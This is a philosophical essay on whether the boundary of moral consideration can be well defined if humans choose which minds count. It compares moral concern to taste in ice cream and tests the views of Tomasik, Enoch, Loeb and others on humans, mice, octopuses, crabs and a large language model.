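# Whether the boundary of moral consideration can be well defined if humans decide which minds count

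## The objection and the distinctions it depends on

People give a being moral consideration when they count its interests for its own sake. A farmer who treats a hen's broken leg because it hurts the hen is giving the hen moral consideration, but a farmer who treats it only because lame hens lay fewer eggs is not. Philosophers call a being whose interests count in this way a moral patient, and the boundary of moral consideration is the line, sharp or blurred, between the minds that are moral patients and everything else. Nearly everyone puts adult humans inside the boundary and stones outside it, but insects and computer programs are harder to place.

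Much of the argument over the boundary of moral consideration is about which property puts a being inside it. Some writers say it is the capacity to suffer, others the capacity to reason, and each side usually thinks the other is mistaken. A number of philosophers and forum writers doubt that anyone in this argument can be mistaken in the way a chemist can. They think no fact of nature settles which minds matter, so humans have to decide. This seems to imply that the boundary is not well defined, though that may not follow, since people sometimes draw very definite lines. If it did follow, it would be a problem for anyone who wants to reduce suffering or write a law against cruelty, because they need to know whom to protect.

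### Two statements of the objection

Brian Tomasik's essay *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, written mostly in 2013, starts from the goal of reducing suffering. Anyone with that goal has to establish which things can suffer, and how much. Tomasik thinks this question, unlike the same question about mass, has no well-defined answer, and that people must instead "choose what kinds of things we want to care about as being suffering". In principle they could choose anything, but he adds that in practice most people feel obliged to treat two things similarly if they differ only trivially.

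Quick emotional reactions can misfire, so Tomasik does not mean that people should follow them. Someone may recoil when a knife cuts into an animal that is already dead, or feel nothing for victims who are far away or ugly. Reflection corrects such reactions with ordinary facts, such as the fact that a dead animal can't feel the knife. But people also change which beings they care about on reflection, as when someone who already cares about humans everywhere begins to care about animals and then has to ask about insects. Choosing which minds count seems to mean mainly this second kind of change. Tomasik expects people to be guided in it by similarities among minds and by what they fundamentally care about in other minds.

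A more recent version begins in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realism here means the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. In *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, AlexMennen (2025) rejects this view ("Moral realism is false") and concludes that there is no ground truth, or answer against which someone could check an opinion, about which minds are moral patients. AlexMennen argues that moral agents therefore have to form their own opinions about what matters, and that when they form better ones after studying a strange mind, they have not discovered anything that was already there.

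Readers of the post challenged its premise, moral anti-realism. One asked what had settled the question of realism. AlexMennen answered that evolution explains human moral judgement well, as an adaptation for cooperation and resolving conflicts, while perception of objective moral facts explains it badly. The reader replied that the origin of people's moral judgements doesn't show whether moral facts exist; at most, it suggests that the morality people grow up with may miss those facts. AlexMennen responded that objective moral facts would be complicated, and that complicated things are unlikely to exist if nobody has evidence for them. Neither persuaded the other, but AlexMennen did grant that the argument "crucially relies on moral anti-realism" and that the post does not defend this premise. The post was aimed at people who already reject realism but have not worked out what this implies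 for moral patients.

So a convinced realist can reject the premise. For everyone else, including realists who are unsure, the interesting question is what follows if it is true.

### Criteria, extensions and two kinds of question

A criterion is the property that someone says makes a being a moral patient, such as the capacity to suffer. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "moral patient" is the set of all moral patients. Two people can share a criterion and still disagree about the extension. For example, both may hold that the capacity to suffer is the criterion, while one thinks that crabs suffer and the other thinks they do not.

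Tomasik's essay shows that even someone who chooses a criterion himself can be surprised by what it covers. He proposes the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, under which two versions of a person's brain deserve equal moral weight if the person cannot tell from the inside which one they are. Surgeons could then replace every neuron with a silicon chip that does the same job, and the weight would stay the same. The type of wiring is irrelevant, and so is the way the brain stores its memories. The criterion even seems to cover a program that only updates a long list of the positions of every particle in a human body, a result he has some trouble accepting. He also finds that it covers too little. He can tell himself apart from a farmer in rural Mexico by checking whether he can do integral calculus, yet the farmer obviously deserves moral consideration too. In a note from 2016 he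 adds that "telling oneself apart" is itself hard to define for a person who can neither speak nor move.

A claim is stance-dependent if it is true because of the attitudes, choices or responses of some person or group. A banknote's value is stance-dependent, for example, while its weight is stance-independent. A question is determinate if it has a definite answer, whether or not anyone knows it, and indeterminate if it has none. Indeterminacy often comes from borderline cases, where a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The boundary of moral consideration is well defined if, for every mind, the question of whether it is a moral patient is determinate.

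People tend to conflate these two ideas when they use the word "realism". In the comments under *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, for example, two people disagreed about how to classify the moral theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who ties what is right to what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. One commenter called the theory realist because it makes moral statements true or false and lets people be wrong about them. Another called it relativism at the level of a group because nothing beyond human values makes those statements true. Both descriptions are accurate, since moral claims are stance-dependent under this theory but are also meant to be determinate. AlexMennen, who doubts that the theory works, said that whatever label it deserves, it implies a fact of the matter about whether a given AI is a moral patient.

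### Unknown answers and missing answers

Nobody knows what Julius Caesar weighed on the day he died, and nobody is likely to find out, but he had a definite weight. Nobody knows how many clouds were over Rome that day either, but there may be no exact number to know, because people have no rule for when two patches of vapour count as one cloud. People ordinarily describe both questions as unanswerable, and discussions of other minds often confuse a fact nobody knows with a question that has no definite answer.

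They matter most for phenomenal consciousness, which means there being something it is like to be in a state. Felt pain is the usual example, and many people think that a being without felt experience cannot suffer. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls the question whether AI systems can be conscious "currently intractable in its direct form", in part because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. The word "currently" allows that this could change. AlexMennen thinks the question is incoherent because humans developed the concept of consciousness for reasoning about one another. Both advise against tackling the question directly, but a good theory of consciousness would help a great deal if Comșa is right about the obstacle, and might not help if AlexMennen is right.

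Both kinds of gap appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the notes of a discussion between Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at that grant-making organisation. Both men thought that consciousness is physical, and that what counts is what the parts of a system do rather than what they are made of. Muehlhauser said he would need a better functional understanding of the insect brain before he could tell whether his moral concern extends to insects. He had at least a rough criterion but lacked information about insects.

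Tomasik gives every electron a very small moral weight because he thinks everything fits the concept of consciousness at least slightly. Muehlhauser gives electrons none. He compares the idea to telling an admirer of modern Ukrainian architecture that sea slugs are a little bit like it and so deserve a little admiration. Their disagreement doesn't seem to come from a missing measurement of electrons. According to the notes, moral intuitions are hard to adjudicate because there may be no experiment or investigation that could decide between conflicting views. But a question can have an answer even if no test can settle it. A realist would say that one of the two men is wrong about electrons and that nobody has a way of showing which.

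AlexMennen's post considers someone who has a well-formed opinion on every purely moral question but does not know all the facts about some mind. AlexMennen says there would still be a fact of the matter about whether that mind was a moral patient for this person. It would be one if the person would consider it morally relevant on knowing all the facts about it. This fact would depend on the person's own attitudes, but it would hold even if the person never learned it. AlexMennen thinks nobody is in this position, since people have no settled opinion on many moral questions and lack the concepts even to consider some of them. If that is why moral patienthood is indefinite, the indefiniteness comes from gaps in what people think, and the falsity of moral realism is not enough to produce it.

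### Three claims inside the objection

People who raise the objection tend to state it in a single breath. It contains three claims, joined by two inferences:

1. Humans set the boundary of moral consideration.
2. So there is nothing to discover about where it lies.
3. So the boundary is not well defined.

An argument against realism only partly supports the opening claim. If it succeeds, it shows that no boundary exists independently of what people think. It doesn't show that humans have set one, which would require an account of which humans did so and by what act. Perhaps nobody has set it yet. Tomasik says that people need to choose, which suggests that they haven't done so.

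The inference from "humans set it" to "there is nothing to discover" also needs further support. A parliament decides who owes income tax, but accountants still have to find out whether a particular person owes any. Similarly, if people settled on the capacity to suffer as their criterion, biologists could investigate whether crabs have it. A defender of the objection therefore has to show that human choice settles more than the criterion. Both writers say something like this. Tomasik holds that we also choose what to mean by "suffering", so biologists have no finished concept to apply. AlexMennen calls it incoherent to make moral judgements depend on supposedly factual questions about whether a mind is "conscious". A defender could also say that people choose mind by mind, without any criterion, though this is in tension with Tomasik's wish to treat similar things similarly. These replies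 are substantive, but they are claims about particular concepts and do not follow simply from the fact that humans do the choosing.

Even if human decisions alone settle the boundary, it may still be well defined, because people may have decided it exactly. To conclude that it is not well defined, one has to add that the decision is vague, that it leaves cases out, or that it differs from person to person with no basis for preferring one person's decision over another's. Each of these is a claim about human attitudes and language, and each could be true of some minds but not others. AlexMennen relies chiefly on the claim that the decision leaves cases out.

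A person can also hold the last claim while rejecting the other two. A realist might think that moral status is stance-independent but fades out gradually somewhere among the simpler animals. The boundary would then be blurred even though nobody had set it.

### Dependence and definiteness vary separately

Four everyday examples show the combinations.

| | Sharp | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **People found it** | hydrogen | mountain |
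| **People decided it** | voting age | tall |

An atom is hydrogen if it has exactly one proton in its nucleus. This was true before there were chemists, and no atom is a borderline case between hydrogen and helium. Mountains also existed before anyone had a word for them, and surveyors can measure their height. But no exact height separates a hill from a mountain, and no exact stone marks where a mountain ends and the valley begins. The mountain fits its place least well of the four entries, because usage partly determines where "hill" gives way to "mountain". A strict reader might therefore move it down a row, although the rock itself doesn't depend on usage.

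Legislators chose the voting age, often eighteen, and could have chosen sixteen or twenty-one. Even so, whether a given citizen is old enough to vote on election day has a definite answer, and people can be ignorant of it or wrong about it, for example if a fire destroys the birth records. The meaning of "tall" also depends on people, since it comes from how speakers use the word, but no legislature has set a threshold for it. A man of 1.80 metres may be clearly tall in one country, a doubtful case in another and short on a basketball team, and no further measurement of him would settle the doubtful case.

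Boundaries that people decide can be sharp, like the voting age, or vague, like the boundary of "tall". Those who raise the objection therefore need a reason to think "moral patient" is vague like "tall", and their opponents need a reason to think it isn't. The voting age is a number set by a recognised authority, and it refers to age in years, which everyone measures in the same way. It isn't clear that minds have either a recognised authority to set the boundary or a feature that everyone measures in the same way.

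### Five minds

Arguments about the boundary become vague without cases to test them on, so it helps to use the same five throughout: a human adult, a mouse, an octopus, a crab and an artificial system.

The human adult serves as a control. If no ground truth makes a computer program a moral patient, then none makes a human being one either. A commenter on *Against asking if AIs are conscious* made this point by imagining a "hamun", a creature essentially like a human that engineers had built as a biological AI. The commenter asked whether AlexMennen's premises leave any certainty that a hamun matters, or any way to preserve the conviction that humans do. Most people would give up a theory of the boundary before they would treat the moral status of humans as an open question.

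The mouse is a mammal, and its brain has the same main parts as a human brain. The octopus solves problems and explores, but its ancestors split from those of humans more than 500 million years ago, and most of its nerve cells are in its arms. The crab has a far smaller nervous system, and cooks in many places still boil it alive. AlexMennen's reasoning suggests that human concepts work worse as the distance from humans grows. Those concepts seem much less futile for thinking about bats than about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because bats and humans share a long evolutionary history and researchers can compare their brain circuits. By that reasoning, the mouse should be the easiest of the four non-human cases, and the octopus and the crab should be harder.

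The artificial system is a large language model running on ordinary computer chips. It has no animal ancestors and no body, but it talks fluently about feelings because it learned from text that humans wrote. In *The stakes of AI moral status*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) agrees with an earlier expert report that moral patienthood in AI systems is a realistic possibility for the near future. The system resembles humans almost only in what it says, while the crab resembles them in its nerves and its behaviour around injury, so a criterion that includes one may well exclude the other.

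## The comparison with ice cream flavours

Someone who thinks that humans set the boundary of moral consideration may explain the idea with ice cream. Some people prefer chocolate and others prefer vanilla, and nobody is mistaken, because nothing in nature makes one flavour better than the other. On this view, caring about crabs is like preferring chocolate, and a person who leaves crabs out isn't making a mistake either. The comparison comes from debates about morality in general. The philosophers who developed it were asking whether cruelty or racism is wrong in the way that a food is nasty, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to which minds count.

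Even with ice cream flavours, an answer can depend entirely on what people like and still be definite. People who use the comparison usually want it to show that there is no right answer apart from what people like, and therefore no definite answer.

### Facts about taste

Anna prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. This claim is stance-dependent, since it would be false if her tastes were different. It is also true, and her brother would be wrong if he thought she preferred vanilla.

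In *Gastronomic Realism*, Don Loeb (2003) distinguishes facts about people's tastes from the claim that some foods are simply better than others, whoever is eating them. Maple candy tastes sweeter to the average person than horseradish does, Loeb dislikes green peppers, and nearly everyone likes ice cream. Nobody doubts that there are ordinary psychological and social facts like these, but people do dispute whether some foods are simply better. A person can therefore deny that chocolate is better than vanilla and still accept facts about who likes what. If human attitudes fix the boundary of moral consideration, they do so through ordinary facts of this kind.

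"Asparagus is tasty" is a harder case because it doesn't mention an eater. Shamik Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, treats its truth as depending on a point of view, in this case a palate. People can still get it wrong, because someone who finds asparagus disgusting can think "asparagus is tasty", which is inaccurate from their own point of view.

Football's offside rule, like income tax, depends on people in a different way from taste. People invented the rule, but as Dasgupta points out, whether a striker is offside depends only on where the players are. If people had settled on a criterion for being a moral patient, "the crab is a moral patient" would be like "the striker is offside". If each person who said it were reporting a personal response to crabs, it would be like "asparagus is tasty". Anyone who compares moral consideration to ice cream flavours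 is assuming that claims about which minds count are personal reports of this second kind.

Dasgupta also describes two things that can happen when points of view differ. Two people facing each other across a dinner table may disagree about whether the salt is to the right of the pepper, but the disagreement ends once they notice where each of them is sitting. Now suppose that to think charity good is to have a plan for everyone to promote charity in certain situations. Someone with this plan may be in conflict with someone who lacks it, and pointing out that they see things differently doesn't help, because that difference is the conflict. Disagreements about whether crabs count look more like the second case. A cook who thinks they count usually wants other cooks to stop boiling them alive, while people who like chocolate rarely mind what anyone else orders.

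### Anna at the counter

Suppose someone records what Anna chooses at an ice cream counter. On ten visits she chooses between chocolate and vanilla, and she takes chocolate every time. On ten other visits she chooses between pistachio and coffee, and she takes pistachio six times and coffee four times. The counter also sells durian, a tropical fruit with a very strong smell, which she has never tasted.

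If Anna had no preference and chose between chocolate and vanilla as if by tossing a coin, the probability of her taking chocolate ten times in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Her preference for chocolate is therefore almost certainly real. Choosing pistachio over coffee six times out of ten is much weaker evidence of a preference, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time. She may slightly prefer pistachio, or she may have no preference. She may also like coffee in the afternoon and pistachio after dinner, in which case she has two settled preferences that are combined in the record.

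Ten visits give the observer too little information, and more would help with that. If she took pistachio 600 times in 1,000, luck would be a very poor explanation, and it would be a definite fact that she takes pistachio about six times in ten. But the observer might then have all the information there is, and the question of which flavour she prefers might still have no answer, because her attitude may consist of nothing more than wavering in that proportion.

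Anna has no preference about durian yet, though it may already be true that she would like it. If she would like it however she first tasted it, then her present tastes arguably determine the answer, and she just doesn't know it. But her reaction might depend on whether she tries it frozen or fresh, or on whether a friend grimaces first. In that case there are several answers, one for each way of first tasting durian, and her present tastes don't determine which one is right.

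Extra knowledge doesn't always help either. Loeb seems right that a child who refuses to taste tripe can't compare it with macaroni and cheese. But Loeb's son tasted haggis, a Scottish dish made from a sheep's insides, and thought it excellent until he found out what was in it, when he decided it was awful. Loeb suggests, not altogether seriously, that the boy was a better judge before he knew. Someone else could say he was a better judge afterwards, and his two reactions don't settle which view is right.

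Attitudes to minds seem to come in the same three conditions. Concern for a human adult is like Anna's preference for chocolate, since most people would give the same answer on any day. For many people, concern for a crab is more like pistachio. They feel sorry for a crab struggling in a pot but order crab a few days later, and people who answer the same moral question twice don't always give the same answer. Concern for an artificial system is like durian, because many people have had no occasion to form a view. Until a few years ago, hardly anyone had talked to a machine that could talk fluently about its feelings. The haggis problem may also arise here, since someone who is moved by a chatbot's talk of loneliness may stop being moved after learning that it picked up such talk from human writing. People can argue about whether this knowledge corrected the response or spoiled it.

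These matches vary from person to person, and a vegan may be as settled about crabs as Anna is about chocolate. But even for one person, a boundary based on attitudes would be definite for some minds and indefinite for those about which the person wavers or has no attitude yet. Being a matter of taste doesn't itself make a preference indefinite, since chocolate is as much a matter of taste as pistachio and Anna has a definite preference about chocolate.

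### Two tests for objectivity

Some philosophers think comparing morality to taste is a basic mistake. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch argues that people do not treat their own moral views as tastes, even if they say they do.

Enoch starts with a joke borrowed from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child who hates spinach says he is glad he hates it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it, and he wouldn't have that reason if he liked it. Enoch then imagines a woman who is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and that is false. This isn't funny, because the facts of astronomy would be the same whatever she believed. Finally, a man is glad he didn't grow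 up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch finds this about as unfunny as the astronomy version, and concludes that people treat the wrongness of slavery as independent of what they like or dislike.

The spinach test is easy to apply to minds. A man who says he is glad he wasn't brought up to enjoy dog fights, because he would have enjoyed them and they are cruel, sounds sensible. If he says he is also glad he wasn't brought up to worry about electrons, because he would have worried about them and they don't matter, some people will hear a joke and others won't. The test seems to give its clearest results for the minds that people were already sure about.

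Enoch also asks what it feels like to take part in a disagreement. When two people argue about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate, each seems to be stating a preference and perhaps trying to persuade the other to share it. When they argue about whether human activity contributes to global warming, they seem to be trying to find out something that is true whatever they prefer. Enoch reports that arguing about abortion feels to him exactly like arguing about the climate, and he predicts that his readers will find the same. He thinks the contrast also holds when a person is thinking alone. Someone choosing a chocolate bar is asking what she likes, but someone wondering whether abortion is wrong doesn't seem to be asking about her own preferences.

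This evidence is hard to apply to the boundary, because most arguments about crabs are partly about facts. Two people who disagree about whether a crab feels pain in boiling water are disagreeing about what goes on inside the crab, so their disagreement naturally feels factual. A fairer test would need two people who agreed on everything else about the crab but still disagreed about whether it counts. Tomasik and Muehlhauser came fairly close to this when they disagreed about electrons, and Muehlhauser's comparison with admiring a style of architecture sounds much like taste. A real disagreement also doesn't have to mean that somebody is wrong. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* describes moral conflicts in which people tended to say that the two speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect.

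Enoch's tests show that moral talk "aspires to objectivity", but he says that whether there are objective moral truths is another question. He thinks religious talk passes the tests too, at least for many believers. A devout Catholic may hold that the Church's doctrines would still be true if he had lost his faith, but this doesn't make the doctrines true or atheism false. Enoch's third test, which asks whether discrimination would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, has the same limit. So someone who thinks nothing in nature settles which minds count can accept all of Enoch's results and say that people talk as if something did.

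### One scoop for two people

Another of Enoch's arguments depends less on how things seem and more on how people ought to treat each other. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he imagines that he and a companion can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. He wants chocolate and his companion wants vanilla. He thinks he should be willing to compromise, perhaps on strawberry if it is the second choice of both. In many moral disputes, though, nobody has to look for a compromise, and one side may stand its ground.

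In a review of Enoch's 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Andrew Sepielli illustrates the contrast with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for the owner, and the other wants to torture it. The first person shouldn't offer to toss a coin. Factual disputes often work the same way. Björnsson and Francén Olinder discuss an example in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* in which two people have to defuse a bomb, and one of them correctly believes that they should cut the red wire. That person shouldn't agree to toss a coin with someone who wants to cut the blue one.

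*Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, sets out Enoch's argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Suppose that moral judgements only report simple preferences, like preferring tennis to the cinema.
2. Then moral conflicts are only conflicts between preferences.
3. In a conflict between preferences, people should look for an impartial solution, and it is wrong for anyone to insist on getting their own way.
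4. So in a moral conflict, people should look for an impartial solution.
5. But in many moral conflicts a person may stand firm, and sometimes ought to.
6. So moral judgements do not only report simple preferences.

Enoch calls the principle in step 3 Impartiality and accepts that it has exceptions. He also concedes that the view in step 1 is a caricature that nobody holds. The argument therefore matters only if it also works against better versions of the view that morality depends on attitudes, and several philosophers doubt that it does.

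One reply is that moral attitudes differ in kind from a liking for tennis. Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that moral attitudes may function to help people cooperate. If so, they would lead people to compromise when mere likings conflict, because people cooperate badly when everyone insists on their own way. But moral attitudes could hardly guide people through such conflicts if people treated them as one more liking to bargain over. On this account, people who reject realism can accept steps 3 and 5 together. Sepielli reports a shorter reply that even a simple subjectivist can give, which is that they may just want to compromise about dinner but not about dogs. Sepielli notes that anyone who finds this explanation poor seems to have rejected simple subjectivism already.

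Kate Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that whether people may stand firm depends on whether their dispute is a moral one. They think people may stand firm when it is important that they get their way. Suppose two friends plan to spend an afternoon volunteering. One thinks it would be morally a little better to help an amateur film society, and the other would rather help give tennis lessons to troubled youngsters. They have a moral disagreement, but neither should insist on their choice. Now suppose one friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog, precisely because it is wrong, and the other would rather play tennis. They agree about the morality of torturing dogs, but the friend who prefers tennis should still refuse to compromise.

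Manne and Sobel also imagine a married couple, Jack and Jill, who share their evening meals. Jack wants to add shrimp. Manne and Sobel think Jill may refuse if she believes eating shrimp is wrong, and may equally refuse if she just finds shrimp disgusting, because it is important for people to have a veto over what they eat. If they are right, we cannot infer from Jill's right to refuse whether the moral status of shrimp is a matter of taste. They leave open whether every stance-dependent view can make sense of something being important in general, rather than important to somebody. The crudest such views may be unable to.

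Sepielli's own reply bears most directly on the boundary. Sepielli thinks Impartiality already favours standing firm in the case of the stray dog, because the dog is a party to the conflict. One person has a weak interest in torturing it. The other person's weak interest and the dog's extremely strong one weigh against that. Enoch could answer that an impartial weighing would still give the torturer's wish a little weight, though it deserves none. Sepielli responds that impartiality means everyone matters, which doesn't imply that every preference does, and that offensive preferences may count for nothing.

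This seems right about the dog, but it can't help anyone find the boundary, because counting the dog as a party already puts it inside. Suppose one cook wants to drop a live crab into boiling water and another wants to let it go. A coin toss may be perfectly fair if the cooks are the only parties, but it is unfair to the crab if the crab counts as a third. The cooks would have to settle whether the crab counts before they could tell which solution was impartial. People are also likely to be less certain that the second cook must refuse all compromise than that the dog's defender must, and stunning the crab first is a fairly obvious compromise, like strawberry in the ice cream case. So step 5 of the argument is most convincing for minds that people hardly disagree about.

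### Realism about food

Loeb, who rejects moral realism, uses the evidence that moral realists offer for their view to build a case for gastronomic realism, the view that some foods are better than others, whatever anyone believes. His case makes it harder to take for granted, as everyone so far has, that there is nothing to be right about when people compare ice cream flavours.

Realists say that people experience moral value as part of the world and talk about it as if they were stating facts. Diners do the same when they say that the snails were magnificent, and Loeb adds that it would be normal to call someone a philistine for failing to see that good Vermont maple syrup is better than a cheap brand. Realists attribute much moral disagreement to ignorance, upbringing or distraction, and point out that people also agree on a lot. People disagree about food for similar reasons, and they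 agree on a lot there too, for example that sand is unpleasant to eat. Some realists argue that moral facts explain events. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, for example, said that a naval officer did little for the Donner Party, a group of settlers stranded in the snow, partly because the man was no good. Loeb says that one can similarly explain why no company has brought out ketchup and onion ice cream by saying that it would be awful.

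Enoch's spinach test gives mixed results for food as well. A woman might say she is glad she grew up in Lyon, because elsewhere she might have come to like processed cheese, and processed cheese is terrible. She sounds much less confused than the child with the spinach.

Loeb ends by withholding judgement on whether these parallels refute the argument for moral realism. He was at first tempted to think they do, because if the evidence for moral realism would also establish an absurd view about food, it proves too much. But the parallels could also mean that realism about food is less absurd than it sounds. One possible difference he mentions is that moral demands seem to apply to people whatever they want, while demands about food ordinarily don't.

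Claire Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, asks why realism about ice cream sounds silly. A plausible answer is that people seem entitled to differ. It would be strange to insist that either someone who likes vanilla or someone who likes peanut butter cup has got something wrong, and this seems to count against any value that is there for both to find. Kirwin replies that people may be good at noticing different values, much as a janitor and a botanist notice different things in the same office. On this view, both flavours are really good in different ways, and liking one doesn't mean judging it to be better. A person who dislikes all ice cream is missing something but isn't mistaken, just as a colour-blind person needn't have any mistaken beliefs about colour.

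Kirwin claims only that a realist can allow for differences in taste, not that this proves realism. With so many different kinds of value, Kirwin thinks, a realist will have to deny that every comparison between them has a determinate answer. Peanut butter cup and vanilla might both be good whatever anyone thought of them, and there might still be no answer to which is better. Anna's preference for chocolate, by contrast, is definite even though it depends on her.

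Applied to minds, Kirwin's account of taste fits affection better than moral consideration. A woman who loves her own cat more than her neighbour's hasn't said anything against the neighbour's cat. She and her neighbour just have different favourites. But if she says that the neighbour's cat doesn't count at all, she is denying something the neighbour accepts, not just noticing a different good, and she may act on that denial.

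### What an excluded mind can lose

Loeb asks what would follow if gastronomic realism were true. A person might find that some excellent food tasted awful to her no matter how often she tried it, and Loeb thinks it would be quite reasonable for her to eat something worse that she enjoyed. He says people face a similar decision about morality, because even if there are moral facts, each person still has to decide whether to be guided by them. But the two decisions differ in who bears the consequences. A diner who gives up on caviar affects only herself, while a person who decides to ignore the moral status of mice may leave them to die slowly in glue traps, which harms the mice if they can suffer.

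The most important difference between choosing a flavour and choosing which minds count is probably that a rejected flavour loses nothing, since nothing can go well or badly for vanilla. It may seem that only a realist can appeal to this difference. If the boundary depends on human attitudes, it seems that a mouse's pain matters only because people care about it, and that nothing would be lost if they stopped caring.

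But a stance-dependent view doesn't have to say this. On such a view, people's attitudes decide whether the mouse's hurt counts, not whether the mouse is hurt, and an attitude can apply to times when the person no longer holds it. Suppose Anna learns that by next summer she will have stopped liking chocolate. She then has no reason to stock up on it for then, because she wants it only for as long as she likes it. Now suppose she cares about mice and learns that by next summer she will have stopped caring. This gives her no reason to disregard next summer's mice. If anything, she has a reason to do something for them now, while she still wants to, because traps will hurt them just as much once she has stopped caring.

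Björnsson and Francén Olinder distinguish between two kinds of standard that people use to decide what to do. Someone might try to maximise total happiness, or might try to do so only for as long as she cares about everyone's happiness. Only the second standard includes her own attitude as a condition, and a person who rejects realism can adopt the first. The child's rule about spinach includes his dislike as a condition, which is why he sounds silly when he imagines liking spinach and still wants to avoid it. The man who is glad that he never learned to enjoy dog fights objects to what happens to the dogs, so he can imagine enjoying the fights and still object to them.

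A realist may think this isn't enough. Anna's later self will see her present concern as a phase, and on a stance-dependent view there may be nothing outside the two of them to show which one is right. But her concern, while it lasts, is quite unlike her liking for chocolate, and she can say what a mouse stands to lose without settling whether moral realism is true.

It is harder to say what the artificial system stands to lose. If nothing can go well or badly for it, leaving it outside the boundary harms it no more than Anna harms vanilla. If something can, the harm may be serious, and people could do it without ever deciding whether the system counts. Anna can go her whole life without trying durian and nobody will be worse off, but people who have not yet formed a view about artificial systems are already using them, and for now they mostly treat them as things that don't count.

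## What it could mean for humans to set the boundary

When people say that humans set the boundary of moral consideration, they could mean, among other things, that humans set it by how they treat other beings or by forming views about what a being needs in order to count. Someone who treats a chatbot as a thing, without ever wondering whether it counts, has helped to set a boundary only in the first sense. Whether there is anything to discover about an octopus's moral status depends a good deal on which they mean.

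### Pluto and the laboratory mouse

In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet of our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its neighbourhood with many other icy bodies, so it no longer counted as a planet. An earlier draft of the definition would have kept Pluto and raised the number of planets to twelve. The choice of definition affected how Pluto was classified, but not its mass or the roughly 248 years it takes to orbit the Sun.

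People could vote on the meaning of "moral patient" in the same way. If they restricted the term to animals with backbones, an octopus would no longer be called a "moral patient", but a cook who had a good reason not to boil it alive before the vote would still have that reason afterwards. In the weakest sense, "humans set the boundary" means only that humans decide what the term means, as they do for every word.

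Setting the criterion is a bigger step. Someone who thinks beings count if they can suffer and someone who thinks they count if they can reason usually mean the same thing by "moral patient". They disagree about which property gives people a reason to treat a being well, and a dictionary couldn't settle that. People may also set how much weight a criterion carries. Two people might agree that suffering is what counts and that octopuses suffer, while one gives an hour of octopus pain as much weight as an hour of equally bad human pain and the other gives it a hundredth as much. If the weight is small enough, a being inside the boundary counts for very little, as with Tomasik's electrons.

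People also decide which beings to protect in practice. The United States Animal Welfare Act leaves out mice bred for research, while the European Union's rules on animal experiments cover both mice and octopuses. Under these two laws, a laboratory mouse moved from Boston to Berlin would gain protection even though nothing about the mouse had changed. Philosophers of all views accept that legislators set boundaries of this kind, but they disagree about whether humans also set the criterion and its weight.

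### Five accounts and an octopus

David Enoch thinks that humans set neither. He calls his view robust realism, and he told Marshall that moral facts do not depend "in their very nature or constitution" on people and their attitudes. He compares someone thinking about morality to a scientist looking for the laws of nature, rather than a legislator making laws. In one sense, he says, nobody decides moral questions, just as nobody decides whether smoking causes cancer, but in another sense everyone does, because everyone decides what to believe. If he is right, the moral status of an octopus doesn't depend on what people think of it, and every human could be wrong about it.

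Facts this independent may be hard to know. On Enoch's view, moral facts have no causal influence, so an octopus's moral status couldn't affect anyone's opinion of the octopus. He accepts that realists have to explain how moral beliefs could still match the moral facts, and he thinks some third thing may explain both. If no such explanation works, an octopus might have a definite moral status that nobody could discover.

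Response-dependence theorists give human responses a much larger part. Peter Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the general form of their definitions, which is roughly this:

> x has property P if and only if any being of sort B who considered x under conditions C would respond in manner R.

For the octopus, B might be adult humans, C might be knowing how an octopus lives and how it behaves after an injury, and R might be concern for the octopus for its own sake. There is then a fact to discover about how such people would respond. But they may not all respond alike. In Vallentyne's example, some responders approve of a form of affirmative action and others disapprove of it, so it is neither permissible nor impermissible. Similarly, an octopus that moved only some of the responders would fall between the beings that count and the beings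 that don't. Vallentyne thinks a theory can be plausible with a few cases like this, but not with too many. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes two ways such a theory could go wrong. Perhaps nothing is a value, because nothing moves everybody, or perhaps value breaks up into fragments.

Vallentyne also points out that definitions of this form are empty if theorists may invent whatever responders they like. Even squareness would depend on responses if the responders were imaginary beings who saw all and only square things as square. So it wouldn't help to say that an octopus counts if a perfect detector of moral patients would care about it.

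Sharon Street prefers a kind of constructivism on which each agent's own values determine what that agent has reason to do. Her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* gives it as one example of an antirealist view, without defending it in detail. On this view, a consideration is a reason for a person if she would still judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium, after testing all her value judgements against one another and resolving the conflicts. Street's example of a possible error is a man who thinks he has reason to treat people worse because they belong to some "out-group". He is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive the testing. A cook who spares mice because they suffer, but doesn't spare octopuses only because they are slimy, may be making the same sort of mistake. But a cook whose values fit together without any concern for octopuses isn't mistaken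 on this view.

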